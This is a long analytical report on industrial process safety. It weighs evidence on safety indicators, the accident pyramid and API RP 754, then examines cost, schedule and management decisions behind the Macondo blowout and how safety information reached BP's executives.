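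OSHA then designed a long, specialised inspection for process safety but rarely used it. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine planned inspections of this kind, none of them at an oil refinery, according to the CSB. State agencies carried out 48, including six at refineries. Federal inspectors also made 77 unplanned inspections, which usually followed an accident or complaint and were narrower. Texas City had a planned process safety inspection under a local programme in 1998, but its injury rate was too low for OSHA's national programme to send inspectors back.

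### What seven clean years can show

Seven years without a lost-time injury is an achievement on a drilling rig, but it doesn't show that the rig is unlikely to blow up. Even seven years without a major accident would be only weak evidence of that.

If the chance of a major accident is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of seven clean years is (1 − p)⁷:

| Yearly chance of a major accident | Chance of seven clean years |
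|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.87 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 |

A rig with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 50 is 20 times as dangerous as one with a risk of 1 in 1,000, yet both will probably go seven years without an accident. The chance of doing so is about 0.87 for the first rig and 0.99 for the second, so seven accident-free years are only about 1.14 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should then be about 53 per cent confident in the lower one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, seven accident-free years rule out only yearly risks above about 35 per cent.

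Favouring the safer figure by 20 to 1 would take about 156 clean years. No single rig lasts that long, but 23 rigs with seven clean years each would provide 161. This is a strong argument for collecting process safety data across an industry, but it holds only if the rigs are similar and every company counts accidents the same way.

One accident is far stronger evidence about a rig's risk than one year without an accident, because an accident is 20 times as likely in a given year at the riskier rig as at the safer one. But the blowout is weaker evidence about the Deepwater Horizon than that factor suggests. People chose to examine this rig because it blew out.

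The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the risk is constant. A drilling rig moves from well to well, and some wells are much harder than others. Equipment wears out, and people may behave differently after a long period without an accident. The Baker Panel warned that such periods can breed complacency and that "people can forget to be afraid". At Texas City, each of the 14 earlier start-ups with high liquid levels made the practice look safer but did not reduce the risk.

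### Do plants with fewer injuries have fewer process accidents?

It is reasonable to expect injury rates and process accident rates to rise and fall together, because a company that trains people well, maintains its equipment and listens to its workers ought to prevent both kinds of accident. Elliott and colleagues called this idea "synergies of excellence" and cited a survey of 12 facilities in which better management practices were closely linked to lower injury rates. The survey did not link those practices to fewer explosions.

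To test the wider claim, the researchers combined two federal databases covering 1996 to 2000 and matched 1,086 facilities across them. One database contained the accident histories that facilities storing dangerous quantities of any of 140 listed chemicals had to give the Environmental Protection Agency, and the other contained injury records collected by OSHA. The researchers asked whether a low injury rate was enough to indicate a low risk of process accidents, and whether a high injury rate indicated a high risk.

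Facilities that had reported a process accident with a death, major property damage, environmental damage, or an evacuation or shelter order had an average injury rate of 2.62, compared with 3.46 at the other facilities. Taken at face value, this would mean that plants with higher injury rates were less likely to have a serious process accident.

The explanation lies in the kinds of plant involved. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and much greater hazards. The researchers therefore gave each facility a hazard score:

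**total hazard = sum, over all listed chemicals on site, of log₂(largest quantity held ÷ reporting threshold)**

A plant holding one chemical at four times its threshold scores 2, as does a plant holding two chemicals at twice their thresholds. Once the researchers compared facilities with similar scores, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either type of process accident they studied. Facilities with injury rates above 10 seemed to have more process accidents that hurt people, but a pattern that strong would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Separate analyses of 335 food plants and 228 chemical plants gave similar results.

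Researchers concluded that the data did not support treating a low injury rate as a sign of low process risk, and gave only marginal support to treating a very high rate as a warning. This matters for OSHA's inspections because an agency that ranks workplaces by injury rate will tend to visit poultry plants before refineries.

The study cannot rule out a modest connection, because only 95 of the matched facilities had reported a process accident with injuries and 53 had reported one with the other serious consequences. Most of these accidents were also far smaller than the one at Texas City. The study was not entirely independent of the Baker Panel's opinion on the same question, since Isadore Rosenthal, a member of the Panel, was one of the study's five authors. It is still much better evidence than the Panel had, because it covers more than a thousand facilities instead of five.

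The evidence also does not clearly support a stronger criticism of BP, that working hard on personal safety makes process safety worse. If that were generally true, plants with low injury rates should have had more process accidents than equally hazardous plants with high ones. On this evidence, a low injury rate does not indicate whether a plant's process safety is good or bad.

More recently, Concawe, a research body for Europe's refining industry, reported that the more serious process safety events in manufacturing rose by over 20 per cent between 2020 and 2021, while personal safety did not change significantly. Of the 513 injuries that caused lost work in 2021, 17, or 3 per cent, came from the most serious category of process event, up from 1 per cent in each of the two previous years. One year's change during a pandemic is weak evidence of a trend, but because so few injuries come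 from serious process events, an injury rate can stay flat while process safety deteriorates.

Few studies have examined this question directly. Most research on workers' perceptions has also emphasised personal safety, as Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023) point out in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*.

### The accident pyramid

Much of the confidence in injury rates comes from the accident pyramid, a diagram with a few serious accidents at the top and many minor ones beneath. The American safety writer H. W. Heinrich popularised the idea in the twentieth century. According to the American Society of Safety Professionals, a later version by Frank Bird has one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

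The ratios describe how often different outcomes occur. Many managers concluded from them that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion. This follows only if both have the same causes.

Suppose a hypothetical site has 600 near misses a year, of which 590 are slips and trips and 10 are releases of flammable vapour. Halving the slips and trips would cut the total by 49 per cent and make the pyramid look much smaller, without changing the chance of an explosion.

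Hallowell and colleagues found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths in 15 years of monthly records from ten construction organisations. They estimated that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in injury rates was random, and that reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

The study's figure of 3.26 trillion hours of work must be wrong, because it would require about 109 million full-time workers in ten organisations over 15 years. A figure of 3.26 billion hours, or about 109,000 workers, would be believable. The error doesn't affect the study's formula for the uncertainty in an injury rate, but it is a reason for some caution about the empirical results. The study also counted deaths of all kinds, not just those in process accidents, so it is stronger evidence against the pyramid than for any particular view of refineries.

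There is also some contrary evidence. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* sorted one company's accidents from 2015 to 2020 by organisational level (group, unit and workshop). The yearly rates at the upper two levels rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.657. The paper treats this as statistically significant, but with only six yearly figures, a rank correlation normally has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The rate at the lowest level moved in the opposite direction. The number of small accidents would therefore have been a misleading guide to the number of large ones, perhaps because people reported small accidents more diligently in some years than in others.

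The pyramid is easier to defend if it includes only events that involve the same hazard, since small events can then be useful warnings of large ones. At Texas City, these warnings included the eight earlier releases from the blowdown stack and the start-ups in which liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge, but not minor injuries such as cut fingers and twisted ankles, which did not involve the same hazard as the explosion.

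### API RP 754

Both the CSB and the Baker Panel recommended that the industry agree on indicators for process safety. The main result was Recommended Practice 754, which the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, published in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. The document adapts the pyramid to process safety by arranging indicators in four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
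|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with the most serious consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps someone off work, a costly fire or a large release | The furnace fire at Texas City in March 2004 |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | A small leak that burns a worker, who needs medical treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Events that put the safety systems to the test | Liquid above the permitted level in a tower |
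| 4 | The condition of the safeguards and the work of maintaining them | The share of inspections or process safety actions overdue |

The first two tiers have common definitions, including thresholds for how much of each type of material has to escape within an hour for a release to count. Companies can therefore publish and compare their results, as Concawe does for Europe. Each site chooses its own measures for the lower two tiers and mainly uses them internally.

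Tier 1 events matter most and are fairly hard to dispute, but a single site may go years without one, which raises the problem of the seven clean years again. Tier 3 and 4 events happen often enough to reveal a trend within months. However, their meaning varies from site to site, and their connection with major accidents depends more on engineering judgement than on statistics.

The CSB called the standard a step forward but complained mainly that it covered onshore plants and was not intended for offshore drilling, and that it put too much emphasis on infrequent events that had already happened. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then the CSB's chair, wanted API to "focus more on leading indicators", according to the agency's 2012 statement.

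Offshore figures illustrate the second complaint. The CSB's presentation lists seven losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico in 2007, eight in 2008 and six in 2009. When the average is seven a year, the count typically varies by two or three through chance alone, so nobody could have inferred a trend. The count fell to four in 2010, even though one of the worst blowouts in history happened that year. The suspension of deepwater drilling after the accident probably helped lower it.

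Smaller events would have been more useful process safety indicators on the Deepwater Horizon. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the crew was slow to respond to a kick, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well. BP studied the event only as a question of geology and lost drilling time. Another Transocean crew had been slow to notice a kick in the North Sea in December 2009. Mud and hydrocarbons reached the rig floor, but nothing ignited and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean wrote an advisory about the North Sea event, but it did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

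A company that recorded how quickly its crews noticed and stopped each kick would have had a direct measure of the barrier that failed on 20 April. In its final volume on Macondo, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board proposed kicks as a "real-time" indicator, as distinct from slower indicators such as patterns in companies' changes to equipment and plans. The Board cited as a model the Norwegian oil company Statoil, which tracked the condition of individual barriers against major accidents.

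According to the same volume, Transocean had recognised before the blowout that it needed process safety indicators. BP had begun to introduce a new safety management system after Texas City, but in its Gulf staff contracts it usually measured only whether managers introduced the system on schedule, which they could do without making any well safer.

### How process indicators can mislead

Elliott and colleagues quote a 2001 passage in which Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued that companies look after what they measure and neglect the rest. He was criticising the reliance on lost-time injuries, but the argument applies equally to leaks, inspections and overdue repairs once a company begins to count them.

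At Texas City, a process safety action counted as closed when someone recorded it as closed, as happened with several work orders for the tower's broken second alarm. The Telos Group's consultants had warned of a "check the box" mentality in which people completed the paperwork and then forgot the risk. Bonuses depended on the closure rate in 2002, so that year's figure of 95 per cent may have been inflated. If so, the fall to 79 per cent reflects fewer false closures as well as less effort to complete the actions.

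An overall closure rate can hide a failure to close the most important actions. Texas City's overall rate was 79 per cent in 2004, but two-thirds of the actions from incident investigations, which dealt with things that had already gone wrong, were still open.

An indicator may also be zero because nobody has defined what to count. At Texas City, a count of operating-limit breaches, a typical Tier 3 measure, would have included none for high liquid in the tower that overflowed, because the computer system had no upper limit for the level. The count would have missed all 15 start-ups in which the liquid rose above the gauge's range.

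The definitions give companies some discretion over how to classify events, even in the upper tiers. The same small leak that injures a worker counts as Tier 1 if the worker misses a day of work and Tier 2 if the company finds light duties instead.

Transocean's experience shows that counting preventive work does not solve the problem. Its crews filled in cards describing the safety behaviour they observed, and the number completed each day was one of the company's key performance indicators, according to the CSB. Crews can easily meet a daily target by inventing cards, which may help explain the false safety observations that Lloyd's Register found.

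Bonuses that depend on process indicators give people a reason to improve the figures without improving the plant. But when bonuses depend only on costs and injuries, people have a reason to neglect everything else, which the process safety manager at Texas City thought had happened after 2003. One partial remedy is to have inspectors who do not receive the bonus test a sample of the repairs marked complete. At Texas City, such a test would have exposed the broken level alarm, however many repairs were recorded as complete.

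## Decisions, cost and schedule on the Macondo well: inquiry and trial evidence

BP paid about $533,000 a day to hire the Deepwater Horizon, or roughly $22,000 an hour. The rig was the largest expense on the Macondo well, so almost any precaution that took time also cost money. According to the National Commission's chief counsel, BP had planned to spend $96 million on the well and had spent more than $142 million by the time it blew out, an overrun of about 48 per cent.

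BP had asked its partners for more money three times, and the last authorisation allowed for a total up to $58 million above the plan. Energy Voice, reporting the offshore regulator's findings, says the overrun was more than $58 million on the day of the accident. That figure doesn't fit the spending figure well and is probably the amount authorised rather than the amount spent.

The well was at least 38 days late. By 20 April it was 43 days late if counted from 8 March, the date by which BP had meant to move the rig to another well, called Nile. Hiring the rig for 43 days cost about $23 million, or half the cost overrun. Much of the trouble came from weather and geology. A hurricane had damaged the first rig, an inflow of oil and gas in March had trapped the drill pipe, and in April mud had leaked into cracks in the rock.

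BP usually measured drilling speed in days per 10,000 feet. One of its engineers put Macondo at about 70, which placed it in the slowest 10 per cent of wells. BP kept a database of the fastest time for each task and compared the rig's performance with it every day. Senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000, based partly on evaluations that included speed and cost. Early in 2010 a senior manager, David Sims, listed finishing wells within their target times as the "#1" priority. The well's risk register, a list of things that could go wrong, covered their effects on time and cost but not on safety.

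Even so, BP's staff almost uniformly told investigators that they had felt no unusual pressure to hurry. BP had also instructed them, in its code of conduct, to stop work if they had a safety concern.

### Nine decisions that raised the risk

*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the final report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, lists nine decisions that raised the risk of a blowout and may have saved time. The Commission thought each had a less risky alternative. BP's onshore staff made six of the decisions. Halliburton, BP's staff on the rig and Transocean's crew each made one, possibly with help from another company.

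| Decision | Less risky alternative | Time saved | Reason offered then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting only six centralizers, devices that hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole | Wait for more of the preferred type | Yes; fitting the 15 available would have taken about 10 hours | Parts might come loose or jam the casing |
| Pumping the cement without waiting for the last stability test | Wait, or change the recipe | Yes | None on record |
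| Not running a cement evaluation test | Run it | Yes | No fluid had leaked into the rock during cementing |
| Separating mud from seawater with leftover material meant for plugging cracks | Use an ordinary, tested fluid | Yes | It avoided disposing of the leftovers onshore as hazardous waste |
| Removing mud from the riser before setting the upper cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP preferred to set the plug in seawater |
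| Setting that plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed | Set it higher | Unclear | BP wanted room to hang heavy pipe for a later step |
| Adding no other physical barrier | Install a mechanical plug | Yes | None on record |
| Accepting the negative pressure test despite conflicting readings | Investigate further | Yes | The "bladder effect" |
| Bypassing the measuring tanks and doing several jobs at once | Measure the returning fluid and do the jobs in turn | Yes | None on record |

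The decision about centralizers is the best documented. BP's design called for at least 16, but the supplier had only six of the type BP preferred, which screwed into place between sections of casing. On 15 April a Halliburton engineer ran a computer model that predicted trouble with so few. If the casing sits off centre, cement flows up the wider side and can leave channels of mud on the narrower one. BP managers arranged to fly out 15 more.

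John Guide, who led BP's operations team for the well, objected the next day. The new centralizers appeared to be the wrong type, with loose collars, and Guide worried that 45 extra pieces of equipment might come off in the well. Guide also wrote that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". Ten hours of rig hire cost about $222,000, less than 0.2 per cent of what BP had already spent. BP used the six centralizers, although another engineer had doubts about using so few. That engineer wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story" and added that repairing bad cement would be better than getting the casing stuck.

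BP's investigators later concluded that the team had been wrong about the type of centralizer. The Commission could not establish that the missing centralizers caused the blowout.

Technicians from the oilfield services company Schlumberger were on the rig to run a cement evaluation test, but BP sent them home on the morning of 20 April. BP's decision tree relied mainly on whether cement or mud had leaked into the rock. None had, but this showed little about where the cement had ended up or whether mud had contaminated it. The Commission and BP's own investigators thought BP should have run the test or found an equivalent. However, the test's instruments cannot examine cement inside the lowest section of the casing. If the oil and gas entered there, as the evidence suggests, the test could have missed the leak.

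The Commission was most troubled by BP's decision to remove the mud from the riser before adding another barrier. On 12 April, BP planned to set the plug less than 1,000 feet below the seabed. By 20 April, the plan was to set it 3,300 feet down, after the crew had removed all the mud above that depth. BP wanted to fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that fixes the casing to the wellhead, as the last step, using the weight of 3,000 feet of pipe to push it into place. BP's specialist in these sleeves had recommended a depth of about 1,300 feet, using heavier pipe. Federal rules normally limited the depth to 1,000 feet, but the regulator approved the deeper plug in less than 90 minutes.

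### How far the list supports a charge of cost-cutting

House members Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, in a letter to BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, described five decisions as "a trade-off between cost and well safety" (US Congress, 2010). One was to use a single long casing instead of a shorter liner. The liner would have cost $7 million to $10 million more, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel plans to ask BP's Hayward about five key decisions*. That difference is about 30 to 45 times the rig cost of fitting the extra centralizers.

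BP's engineers also had technical reasons for choosing the long casing. A liner was easier to cement but theoretically more likely to leak over the life of the well. The engineers switched to a liner when early modelling favoured it, then switched back after a BP expert corrected the model's inputs. The Commission could not tell whether the long casing had contributed to the accident.

BP also pumped only about 350 barrels of mud through the well before cementing, instead of the 2,760 needed to bring mud from the bottom back to the rig for inspection. Waxman and Stupak counted this among the cost trade-offs. But the engineers feared that longer pumping would crack the rock again, which Guide later called the "No. 1 risk". The decision was therefore at least partly a choice between two hazards, in which they accepted a greater chance of bad cement to reduce the chance of losing fluid into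 the rock.

Officials disagreed about the lockdown sleeve. Waxman and Stupak criticised BP for not fitting it earlier. The offshore regulator, renamed BOEMRE after the accident, criticised BP in its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) for making the Deepwater Horizon's crew fit it at all, because this complicated the later steps. The National Commission noted that the industry had not generally treated the sleeve as a safety device at this stage of a well. BP gave the job to the Deepwater Horizon because it could fit the sleeve faster than the rig that would come later.

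William Reilly, the Commission's co-chair, saw a "pattern" in the decisions, according to KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011). Seven of the nine decisions saved time, but most precautions on a drilling rig take time, so leaving one out will usually save some. The Commission also chose decisions that had raised the risk. To show that the team was biased towards speed, investigators would also need to count the times it took the slower and safer course. BP did so at least once, in mid-April, when it added a negative pressure test that its plan had lacked and federal rules did not require.

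Guide's mention of the ten hours is also the strongest evidence about time, but nobody has shown that the centralizers contributed to the blowout. The order of the final steps clearly did contribute, because it left the well with one closed barrier, but the Commission could not tell whether it had saved any time. The list is much better evidence that BP failed to compare risks than that it was saving money.

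### Late changes with little review

BP had a demanding review process for designing a well, in which people from outside the team examined the plan and its balance of risk and value before drilling started. It had no equivalent once drilling was under way. A separate procedure for approving changes covered the design of the well but not operating steps such as the order in which to remove mud and set plugs, and BP used it only three times after the Deepwater Horizon arrived. According to the chief counsel, almost every decision that might have contributed to the blowout came after the main review had ended.

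The plan for leaving the well changed repeatedly in its last eight days. On 12 April one of the well site leaders asked for instructions because "we are in the dark". BP sent the final version on the morning of 20 April, and the rig crew first heard it at an 11 a.m. meeting. The final plan did not explain in detail how to conduct or interpret the negative pressure test.

Guide had complained to Sims on 17 April that the well site leaders were at their wits' end over last-minute changes and felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He also asked, "What is my authority?" BP had recently reorganised so that its engineers and operations staff reported to different managers. Sims, who was leaving for dance practice, replied that some late changes were unavoidable and promised to talk later. Nobody paused the job to complete the planning. Sims later said the message had looked like temporary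 frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support that reading.

An internal BP review in 2008 found that engineers and operating staff in the Gulf did not fully understand major process safety hazards and were missing warning signs before incidents. BP introduced stronger risk assessment in 2010, but not in time for Macondo.

### The gap between the companies' safety systems

The bridging document, which reconciled BP's and Transocean's safety rules, covered six personal safety topics but not blowout prevention.

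According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), BP's new safety management system required the company to extend it to hired rigs through contracts and bridging documents, but BP had not done so at Macondo. A May 2008 presentation to BP's drilling leaders proposed a detailed division of responsibility for risks and barriers between BP and its contractors, but BP never put it into practice. Transocean had rigorous risk management policies but did not apply them to Macondo. Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* reports that a BP manager, asked about introducing the new system in the Gulf, told the CSB, "We were just getting started."

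The missing topic, the negative pressure test, was the one on which BP and Transocean most needed an agreement. Neither company had a written procedure for interpreting the test or had formally trained its staff to do so. BP's well site leaders accepted the bladder effect explanation partly because they trusted the experience of the Transocean man who proposed it. After the accident, Guide insisted that Transocean's crew had been competent to recognise the problem. Transocean replied that its driller and toolpusher (the drilling crew's supervisor) were "tradesmen" who were not qualified to interpret the test. The chief counsel was sceptical because the test checks whether oil or gas is entering the well, which Transocean said its crews were expert at detecting.

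BP had no clear rule requiring the well site leaders to seek advice about a confusing result. Sims and another senior BP manager, both engineers, were visiting the rig during the test, but nobody asked for their advice. Less than a week after the accident, one well site leader emailed colleagues an explanation of the bladder effect, and the manager who had been visiting with Sims replied with several lines of question marks.

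The Commission thought, provisionally, that the well site leaders had not consulted anyone onshore about the readings either. In its final volume, published five years later, the CSB analyses a conversation between a well site leader and an onshore drilling engineer and sets out the differing accounts of it given in interviews.

Information was also lost between BP and Halliburton. BP's engineers thought that Halliburton's cement specialist for the well was not doing "quality work" and had asked for a replacement, but they did not check the specialist's calculations line by line. Halliburton had several test results suggesting that the cement was unstable but did not point them out to BP. One was in a report attached to a March email, and nothing suggests that BP looked at it. When asked why Halliburton had not recommended an evaluation of the finished cement, the specialist said that this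 was not the company's role and that it "was never asked".

### Two warnings not passed on

Transocean's North Sea near miss of 23 December 2009 closely resembled the Macondo blowout. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* identifies the rig as the Sedco 711, which was working for Shell. The crew had tested the only barrier between the reservoir and the rig, decided it was sound and begun replacing mud with seawater. The barrier then failed, which led to 11.2 days of extra work for Transocean and cost the company more than £5 million.

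Transocean learned a good deal from this. In March 2010 it prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail" and that the successful test had made the crew less alert. Only supervisors in the North Sea joined the call to discuss it. On 5 April the company issued instructions that included how to calculate exactly when the liquid in a well would become too light to hold back the reservoir. It posted them on an electronic system that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could use, but did not tell the crew they were there. It issued a fuller advisory on 14 April, six days before the blowout, but sent it only to the North Sea.

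Transocean argued that the warning was irrelevant to Macondo because the North Sea crew was preparing a well for production and a different kind of barrier had failed, and that the advisory only repeated good practice that every crew knew. The chief counsel called the differences cosmetic and found no evidence that the Macondo crew had carried out any of the five steps in the 5 April instructions. Transocean's manager for the rig did not know one of the advisory's main points, that checking the volume of displaced fluid was not enough.

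That answers Transocean's argument about familiar practice fairly well. It is harder to say whether the advisory would have prevented the blowout. A crew that had just convinced itself the well was sealed might have ignored another document, though a direct account of what happened to colleagues four months earlier would have been harder to dismiss.

The other warning came from Macondo itself. On 8 March, oil and gas flowed into the well for about 30 minutes before anyone noticed, according to BOEMRE, or 33 minutes, according to CSB findings reported by the Los Angeles Times. Transocean staff admitted to BP that they had "screwed up by not catching" it. BP did not investigate the delay. Ten of the 11 people responsible for well control that day were also on duty on 20 April, when the response took even longer.

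BP raised the matter informally when Guide asked Transocean's rig manager how to make the crew more aware of hazards. The manager consulted the rig and replied that "none of us could come up with anything we are not already doing". The North Sea advisory contained some suggestions, but Transocean had not yet issued it. When Transocean did, nobody sent it to the people who had been asked for ideas.

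### Did anyone knowingly trade safety for money?

At a public hearing in November 2010, the National Commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said that investigators had so far found no instance of anyone knowingly putting money ahead of safety. Two months later, the Commission was more cautious, writing in a footnote to its final report that it "cannot say" whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. In his own report in February 2011, Bartlit called it a reasonable inference that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not.

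These statements are compatible, but "we found none" is easy to mistake for "there were none". A conscious trade-off of this kind requires that a person knew one option was more dangerous, knew it was cheaper and chose it for that reason. Guide knew that fitting the centralizers would take time but also thought it was dangerous, so the email does not meet all three conditions. The well site leader who defended the bladder effect after 11 people had died may have been protecting a reputation, but the explanation reads more like a sincere mistake than a cover for saving time.

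Bartlit's staff had limited means of finding out whether anyone had knowingly traded safety for money. They could not compel testimony, Halliburton withheld documents, and several of the people who made the last decisions on the rig were dead. The survivors had strong reasons to deny that money had influenced them. But investigators read many internal BP emails, in which employees wrote quite freely about saving hours and about their colleagues' failings. If the Macondo team had openly discussed accepting danger to save money, some trace would probably have turned up. A bias that nobody noticed or discussed would have left much less evidence.

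The Commission's main conclusion was that most of the mistakes came from a failure of management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and from weak regulation. It rejected the idea that a few rogue individuals were responsible, and its conclusion did not depend on motive. It saw nothing wrong with choosing a cheaper method that was equally safe, but said BP's team had no formal way to check whether a cheaper method was as safe. BOEMRE went further and counted BP's "cost or time saving decisions without considering contingencies and mitigation" among the contributing causes, according to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. Even that finding, like the CSB's on cost-cutting at Texas City, concerns the effect of the decisions and the missing precautions.

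The industry disputed the word "systemic". Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, told KUNC that the accident was an exception among more than 42,000 wells drilled in the Gulf. Such disasters are rare by that count, but it covers 65 years of drilling and leaves out near misses, and probably few of those wells combined deep water with fragile, unfamiliar rock.

### The 2014 ruling

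The civil case consolidated about 3,000 lawsuits involving more than 100,000 claimants. Judge Carl Barbier, sitting without a jury, heard the evidence on the causes of the blowout between 25 February and 17 April 2013 and ruled in September 2014. He found BP grossly negligent and Transocean and Halliburton negligent, and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton.

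Barbier defined gross negligence as "an extreme departure from the care required under the circumstances", or a failure to take even slight care. Neither part mentions money or motive, so a court can find a company grossly negligent even if Bartlit was right that nobody knowingly chose money over safety. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a crowded school crossing while reading a message may be grossly negligent without weighing the children's safety against anything.

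The ruling did address state of mind in other ways. *In re* (2014), the court's summary of its conclusions, attributes the spill to both gross negligence and "willful misconduct" and describes BP's conduct as reckless. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that is known or obvious. The court's judgement is harsher than the Commission's, but a person can be reckless without trying to save money. People also ignore risks because they are overconfident, tired or reluctant to contradict a colleague.

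BP argued that it should answer only for conduct it had authorised or later approved. The court rejected this and held the company responsible for its employees' gross negligence, according to JD Supra's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. The finding applies to two BP subsidiaries, not to the parent company, BP p.l.c., so it provides very little evidence of what the parent's executives knew.

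The court's account of how the cement failed centres on an event that is not among the Commission's nine decisions. On 19 April the crew tried to convert valves near the bottom of the casing so that cement could flow down but not back up. The conversion should have taken about 600 pounds per square inch. On the ninth attempt the pressure reached 3,142 before mud began to flow, and the flow never reached the rate needed to convert the valves. BP assumed that they had converted. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that they had not, that the attempt had broken open the lowest section of casing and that the cement had then gone to the wrong place. The court also found that Halliburton's cement was unstable but that this had not caused the blowout, which helps to explain the company's small share of the fault.

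### What the trial could and could not test

BP said in 2011 that it had acknowledged its role from the outset, and it urged the other companies to acknowledge theirs, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). BP maintained that it had relied on Halliburton's cementing expertise, and it contested the claim of gross negligence. Transocean asked the court to limit its liability under a law that protects shipowners. Halliburton maintained that it had pumped the cement as BP directed.

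Witnesses at the trial testified under oath, and lawyers for companies with opposing interests could confront them with their own emails, so convenient explanations were less likely to go unchallenged than in the Commission's voluntary interviews. The trial also took place two years after the Commission reported, so the judge could draw on later evidence.

But each company had a large financial stake in the answers. A finding of gross negligence would expose BP to a much higher civil penalty, which gave BP an incentive to describe its mistakes as ordinary and its opponents an incentive to make them look extreme. Statements that damaged the speaker's own side deserve more weight than those that helped it. The admission by Transocean's staff about the March inflow is a good example, because they made it before the disaster and the litigation that followed.

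A court must also reach a finding on each disputed fact it needs, even if the evidence is uncertain. The court concluded that poor maintenance had stopped the blowout preventer's automatic system from closing the shear ram on 20 April, and that the ram would have sealed the well if the system had worked. The CSB concluded in the same year that the system had probably worked and that bent pipe had stopped the ram from sealing the well. Cross-examination did not settle that question. BP's 67 per cent is a judge's view of how to divide responsibility, not a measurement of how much safer the well would have been with a different procedure.

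Some of the most useful findings had little bearing on who should pay. The chief counsel's team was surprised that the crew had to do basic monitoring calculations by hand, and that the displays had no automatic alarms, like those in aircraft cockpits, to draw attention to signs of an inflow. BP could watch the same data from Houston but had no policy requiring anyone to do so. It had planned a system to give drillers live support from onshore engineers, due to be finished in November 2013.

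## What reached BP's executives and board

The people who could overrule the Macondo team or give Texas City more money relied on written reports, briefings and occasional visits to know what was happening at the sites. In its Texas City report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cited the sociologist Andrew Hopkins in noting that someone in an organisation typically knows about the safety failures behind a major accident before it happens. The decision-makers either never hear about them, or hear and do not act. BP's records contain examples of both problems, but better reporting can fix only the first.

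### How single refineries disappeared from the reports

BP's 1997 policy on health, safety and the environment required the leader of each refinery to send the chief executive an annual report. In practice, the reports went to the refining vice president's staff, who combined them. The refining and marketing division then compiled its own report for the chief executive, John Browne, and a company-wide summary went to the board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, found that the report that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed each refinery's separate results.

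Adding sites together can hide a serious decline at one of them. Suppose five refineries each have 400 leaks in a year. Leaks then rise by 52 per cent at one refinery, as they did at Texas City between 2002 and 2004, and fall by 15 per cent at the other four:

**608 + (4 × 340) = 1,968**

The total has fallen from 2,000, so an executive who sees only the total will think that things are improving slightly.

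In the division's report for 2004, managers told Browne of "real advancements" in safety performance but left out Texas City's three major accidents that year and the three deaths. They did tell the board's committee about the March 2004 furnace fire, in their report for 2003, which they evidently finished the following spring. They attributed the fire to "legacy" failings in process safety. The CSB's statement that reports to the board also omitted the accidents is therefore too sweeping. The CSB may have meant the report for 2004, since the Baker Panel listed the major incidents discussed in the committee's reports and gave none for that year.

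Some information was missing from the sites' records before anyone in London could summarise it. BP asked its sites to record "high potential" incidents, meaning those whose worst outcome would probably have been a major accident. These should outnumber major incidents, just as drivers have more close calls than crashes. But between 2000 and 2004, Texas City recorded three high potential incidents and ten major ones, and Whiting recorded five and 18. The Panel concluded that staff were probably failing to report, or even to notice, many near misses.

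Process safety audits had a similar weakness. The auditors were almost always BP employees and usually spent one week at a refinery. They sent their report to the refinery's manager, who had wide freedom in how to respond. The head of refining and marketing apparently heard only that a site complied or that certain things needed attention. In March 2004, auditors at Texas City noted that the design calculations for many relief valves did not exist, and that the refinery had known this for about ten years. BP did not search its old audits for repeated findings until 2006.

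### What executives heard in person

Executives also met refinery managers, and some of these briefings were much franker than the written summaries. The CSB described four from the year before the explosion.

| Date | Audience | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Head of refining and marketing, visiting Texas City | The injury rate was the "best ever"; the furnace fire was one of several events that had put the refinery behind its reliability target |
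| September 2004 | BP's refining leaders | Texas City was a high-risk site; process safety was as important as personal safety |
| October 2004 | Head of refining and marketing, with the senior executive team | The fatal accidents, with photographs of the dead, and an explanation that stressed casual attitudes to rules and personal risk |
| February 2005 | Two vice presidents for refining, visiting Houston | The Telos findings, the three deaths, overdue process safety actions, budget cuts and a "D" for mechanical availability |

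In July the head of refining and marketing heard about the furnace fire, but as a reliability problem. The managers planned to improve safety by following up on a review of how people carried out hazardous jobs. They had no plan to address the refinery's worsening process safety results.

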